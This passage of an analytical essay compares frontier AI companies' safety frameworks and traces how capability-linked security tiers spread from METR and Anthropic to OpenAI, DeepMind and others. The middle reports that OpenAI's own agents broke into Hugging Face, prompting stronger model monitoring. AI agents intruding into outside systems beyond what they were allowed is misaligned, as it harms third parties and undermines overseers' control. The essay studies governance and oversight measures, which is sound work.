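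OpenAI's staff evidently knew Anthropic's policy well by then. They wrote in one footnote that their new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's updated policy, and in another they credited Meta with informing their criteria for which dangers to track. They also redefined severe harm, previously harm to "many individuals", as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, which is closer to what Anthropic had written in 2023. Because they were willing to borrow from a competitor and admit it, it's more likely that they left out a ranking of attackers deliberately, or at least didn't think they needed one.

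Inexperience with espionage doesn't explain the omission either. Paul Nakasone, who had warned companies about theft while he led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees decisions under the framework.

The 2025 version did add a promise to halt further development of a model with Critical capabilities until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls strong enough for that level. METR had asked for this kind of pause in 2023, and Anthropic had promised one. OpenAI's version applies only at the highest level, and the company had not yet decided what security that level would need. Taken literally, the halt could end once OpenAI had specified the safeguards and controls, but elsewhere in the framework it also requires safeguards to be working during development.

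In 2026, OpenAI produced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has three risk tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control over a model. The tiers describe how dangerous a model is, but the same security measures apply to all of them. These include encrypted weights, approval by several people, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, and restrictions on data leaving the systems where models run. Several resemble Anthropic's ASL-3 measures, but by 2026 OpenAI had legal reasons to adopt them. OpenAI again cited ISO standards and SOC 2, without mentioning RAND's levels.

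OpenAI was more forthcoming about the capability link than it had been in 2023, writing that its approach "draws on the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR". But it was writing for regulators and may have wanted to show that it followed a recognised approach. The acknowledgement covers the general approach, and OpenAI made no similar one for its security controls.

Neither version of the Preparedness Framework includes attacker tiers or RAND's levels, and the governance framework doesn't either. Others have applied RAND's levels to OpenAI, as in the *Financial Times* report on its security.

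The rule about Critical models became relevant in practice in summer 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, reported that OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that early evidence suggested an upcoming model called Astra might have Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. In response, the company strengthened its monitoring of models and the security of its research environments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

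On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the first to cross the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. So the immediate pressure on OpenAI's security rules came partly from what its own systems had done, whereas the security essays had mostly warned about human thieves.

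## What do the other developers' policies show?

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) make a rough comparison group for testing whether the idea of security tiers spread from METR, Anthropic and the people around them. If it did, other companies should have adopted the idea later and cited its source. Companies with few ties to the community should have written security tiers early and independently if any company with valuable models would eventually think of them.

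### Four answers to the same questions

The British government's request before the Bletchley summit is useful because officials asked every company the same questions at about the same time. They asked how each company managed increasingly capable models, including when it would consider further development or deployment unsafe. They also asked how each company protected its systems, including model weights, from theft. The companies published their answers in late October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic published its policy.

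Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) didn't name any conditions under which the company would stop. Amazon wrote that its Titan language models added no safety risk beyond what people could already do with the internet. It also argued that researchers had no shared definition of a capability, and that capability "does not necessarily correlate with risk". That is a fair point, but a company that took it seriously would have little reason to write capability thresholds.

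Amazon wrote much more about security. It limited access to people who needed it, had a second engineer inspect every change to its code, used zero trust, and employed former law enforcement officers to investigate staff. It said its digital and physical security covered the weights of its Titan models. Anthropic had promised several of the same measures for ASL-3. Amazon was already selling access to Anthropic's Claude, so it could easily have known about Anthropic's policy, but it did not propose a similar one.

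Meta (2023) wrote that it matched the security of its computing environments to each project's sensitivity. Its projects ranged from open research on public data to consumer products. Meta had tested whether its Llama 2 model could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and it called the findings marginal. It didn't explain how its security would change if a later model proved more capable in those tests. It repeated the White House commitments on securing the weights of unreleased frontier models.

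Microsoft, which had few community ties, published a link between capability and security before METR or Anthropic did, so its policy is harder to attribute to their influence. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, Microsoft (2023) promised "additional or more stringent security controls" based on risk, for instance to protect highly capable models. It also promised to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model of its own.

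The link was very loose, though. Microsoft didn't define "highly capable", list the additional controls or promise to wait until those controls were ready. Security teams routinely protect riskier things more carefully, and that practice is enough to explain Microsoft's sentence.

In its October answer, Microsoft repeated the promise and said that the processes of the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI dated from 2021. The board's capability thresholds, which governed only the release of models, were therefore in use before ARC Evals existed. The post *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* criticized Microsoft for not elaborating on these thresholds or on past reviews.

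Google DeepMind came closest to a scaling policy. Its security answer mostly described Google's existing practice, including round-the-clock monitoring and a team that looked for insider threats. But in its answer about capability scaling, Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that it was exploring a range of risk categories, each with recommended safeguards. Riskier models might need strict information security, so that dangerous capabilities didn't "irreversibly proliferate". The process it was considering had three stages:

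1. Before training, staff assign the model to a category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models, leaving a margin for error.
2. During training, they check that the model isn't doing much better than expected, and apply safeguards if its category calls for them.
3. After training, they apply the remaining safeguards for the category. An expert committee can relax these if tests and other evidence show that the model is safer than expected.

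Anthropic moved a model to a higher level when tests gave a warning, whereas DeepMind would start from a forecast and use tests to justify moving a model down. If DeepMind had copied Anthropic's five-week-old policy, it would probably have kept more of the procedure. More likely, its staff had already been working on their own version.

| Company, October 2023 | General security practice | Tiers | Link between capability and security |
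|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Under consideration | Yes, but only as something it was exploring |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | One general sentence, first published in July |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No, though security varied with a project's sensitivity | No |

### Google DeepMind writes a framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its scaling policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, on 17 May 2024. Its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, cover models acting on their own, biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A footnote on the first page cites the British guidance, METR's post, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework. DeepMind's safety team later wrote, in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), that the framework broadly follows the same approach as Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

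DeepMind's testing schedule also suggests that it borrowed from Anthropic. DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Anthropic had promised tests after every fourfold increase and every three months. "Effective compute" was not a common term outside a few AI companies, and pairing it with a three-month interval is distinctive enough that DeepMind's staff probably had Anthropic's schedule in mind.

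DeepMind based its security levels for protecting weights on RAND's, but the first version of its policy didn't assign those levels to capability thresholds. It planned to do so in a later version. That September, Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had specified which safeguards went with which capabilities, while DeepMind would decide case by case. DeepMind's first version therefore had no security tiers in the sense of levels that a model must have once it crosses a threshold.

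DeepMind's promise to pause was also weaker than Anthropic's because it included an alternative that could let work continue. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would either pause development or deployment, or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests to warn it earlier.

The second version of DeepMind's policy, published on 4 February 2025, made the missing connection between a model's capabilities and the security it needs (Google DeepMind, 2025). It recommended security at about RAND's second level for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and at about the third or fourth level for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. DeepMind was especially worried about losing control over who had such models, because they could make AI progress too fast for society to manage.

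DeepMind followed RAND's scale more closely than Anthropic had, but it chose a lower level of security for models that could help with biological weapons, the danger Anthropic had studied most. DeepMind chose RAND's second level for these models, while Anthropic's ASL-3 called for security close to the third. So DeepMind borrowed RAND's structure but decided for itself how much protection each danger called for.

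DeepMind later moved closer to Anthropic's position. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, DeepMind raised its security requirement for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed ASL-3 in 2025 to exclude the most sophisticated insiders.

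The same revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels. These trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level.

### Sixteen promises in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, four days after DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

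The signatories agreed to:

- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards;
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights";
- describe what they would do if a model reached a threshold;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't reduce the risk enough.

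In outline, this is what METR had proposed eight months earlier. Governments had now turned it into a commitment that companies from several continents made. METR's August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that only three of the sixteen signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind) had published detailed policies before they signed.

The commitments were much less specific about security. They didn't require a company to define levels of protection or decide which attackers each level should stop. Like the White House commitments, they covered only unreleased weights.

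By 2025, METR's comparison covered twelve companies. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two were the coding start-up Magic and the chip designer Nvidia. A public promise with a deadline got more companies to publish than the British request had, but it didn't guarantee what their policies would contain. Cohere signed in Seoul and published a framework without capability thresholds.

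### Four policies written after Seoul

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their policies in February 2025, when the deadline arrived. xAI published a draft that month and a finished version in August. Their security requirements, as presented in the 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, differ a great deal.

| Company | What triggers stronger security | What the company promises | Attackers it names |
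|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A high or critical risk score | More protection at each score | At high risk, most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Amazon | A critical capability threshold | One set of safeguards, largely based on its existing cloud security | None ranked |
| Meta | A high or critical risk rating | Access for fewer people at each rating, and protection against hacking | None ranked |
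| xAI | No separate trigger | One standard for important information about its models | Motivated non-state attackers |

Microsoft has the clearest security tiers of the four. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) "has its genesis" in the Seoul commitments, according to the document's opening section. Microsoft had promised in July 2023 to guard highly capable models more carefully, but it did not define when it would do so until nineteen months later, after the international agreement in Seoul.

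Meta also has something like tiers. Only a core research team may access a model rated high risk, and only a small number of experts may access one rated critical. But Meta limits the strictest protection to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable. A company could use commercial practicability to excuse weak security, whereas under Anthropic's 2023 rule the cost of security would have been a reason to pause. Meta did promise to stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk enough.

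Amazon changed its position more than the others. In 2023 it questioned whether capability was a good guide to risk, but by 2025 it had critical capability thresholds. In a later report to the OECD, Amazon described testing its models against these thresholds and adding safeguards before deploying any model that reached one. Because this promise concerns deployment, it is less useful against theft than a rule that takes effect during training.

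xAI aims to stop motivated non-state attackers, which is close to Anthropic's aim for ASL-3. However, xAI applies this standard generally, without waiting for a model to reach a dangerous capability. It therefore names an attacker but has no ladder of tiers. The similarity is only weak evidence of borrowing, because by 2025 anyone writing a policy could have found the distinction between states and other attackers in several public documents.

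### Does the pattern fit independent invention?

In October 2023, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had many of the security measures found in scaling policies, although none of the three had such a policy and Amazon doubted the reasoning behind them. These companies had run large cloud businesses for years, and they evidently didn't need the community, or Anthropic, to tell them to restrict access or look for disloyal employees.

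Security tiers tied to capability thresholds fit the other prediction. None of the five companies had published them by the end of 2023. DeepMind cited METR, Anthropic and OpenAI when it published its framework, and Microsoft cited the Seoul commitments. The dates also make it less likely that each company wrote a policy when its own models became dangerous enough. Models at different companies were unlikely to reach that point in the same month, but Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all faced the same deadline.

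Microsoft's July 2023 promise falls between these two results. It shows that a company could arrive at the general principle through ordinary risk management. Later, a more specific practice seems to have spread, in which developers commit in advance to a threshold, state what security it requires, and say what happens if that security isn't ready.

This is not a clean experiment, because by February 2025 companies could read RAND's report and all the earlier policies, and governments had asked for the frameworks. Three companies also wrote their policies for the same summit deadline, so those policies are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

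The companies also had different needs. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 2024 that only developers whose models could plausibly reach catastrophic capabilities needed such a policy. In 2023 Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI for its frontier models, Amazon thought its own models added no risk, and xAI had only just started. Meta had less use for a rule about guarding weights because it was releasing many of them publicly. A company might have had no tiers in 2023 because it didn't have a dangerous model to protect.

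Differences in the companies' size and security experience further complicate the comparison. Google wrote that it had been the first to introduce zero trust, while Anthropic had relied on two part-time security staff the year before its policy. A company still building up its security has good reason to set out stages, while one with mature security may see less point in publishing them. The absence of tiers is therefore weak evidence of how well a company protected its weights, and better evidence of what it was willing to promise in public.

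DeepMind is the best comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI because it was also training frontier models and keeping their weights private, but its own substantial ties to the community weaken the comparison. Allan Dafoe, one of the three people who announced its framework, had founded GovAI, where Lennart Heim worked. Dafoe and many of his DeepMind colleagues had helped write the May 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks, which Google DeepMind cited in its answer to the British government. DeepMind was also developing tests for "autonomous replication and adaptation", a phrase that came from METR.

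The company with the most reason to write a scaling policy was also the one whose staff were most likely to know the people developing the idea, so the comparison can't show whether need or personal ties explain the policy. xAI had some community influence too, because Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had advised it since 2023. Microsoft and Amazon are better examples of companies with few ties to the community, but they had less need for tiers of their own.

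### Did Anthropic's policy bring the others along?

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its policy had encouraged other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards. As evidence, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. OpenAI did so in three months, but DeepMind took eight, which is longer than "a few" suggests.

The claim that Anthropic encouraged the other developers' policies is harder to check than the dates. For OpenAI, the best evidence is the shared wording about containment and deployment. For DeepMind, it is the citation, the similar testing schedule and the safety team's own comparison. This evidence makes it very likely that both companies used Anthropic's policy as an example, but it doesn't show that either would have done nothing without it.

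DeepMind would probably have produced some kind of framework by the Seoul summit even if Anthropic hadn't, although it might have designed the thresholds and tests differently. Its staff had argued for tying security to test results four months before Anthropic published its policy. By October 2023, DeepMind had a team exploring frameworks for frontier models, and the British government had asked for its policy. It published its framework just before the summit, where companies without one had to promise to write one.

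Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise its influence. It was explaining why it was replacing some hard commitments with public goals, and the original policy looked more worthwhile if it had encouraged competitors to improve their safeguards, which was one of its aims. But Anthropic's claim of success is somewhat more believable because the same post admitted that the policy had mostly failed to create agreement about AI risks and that government action had been slow.

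Even if Anthropic was right about the frameworks, the effect on security came more slowly. DeepMind didn't assign security levels to its capability thresholds until almost seventeen months after Anthropic published its policy.
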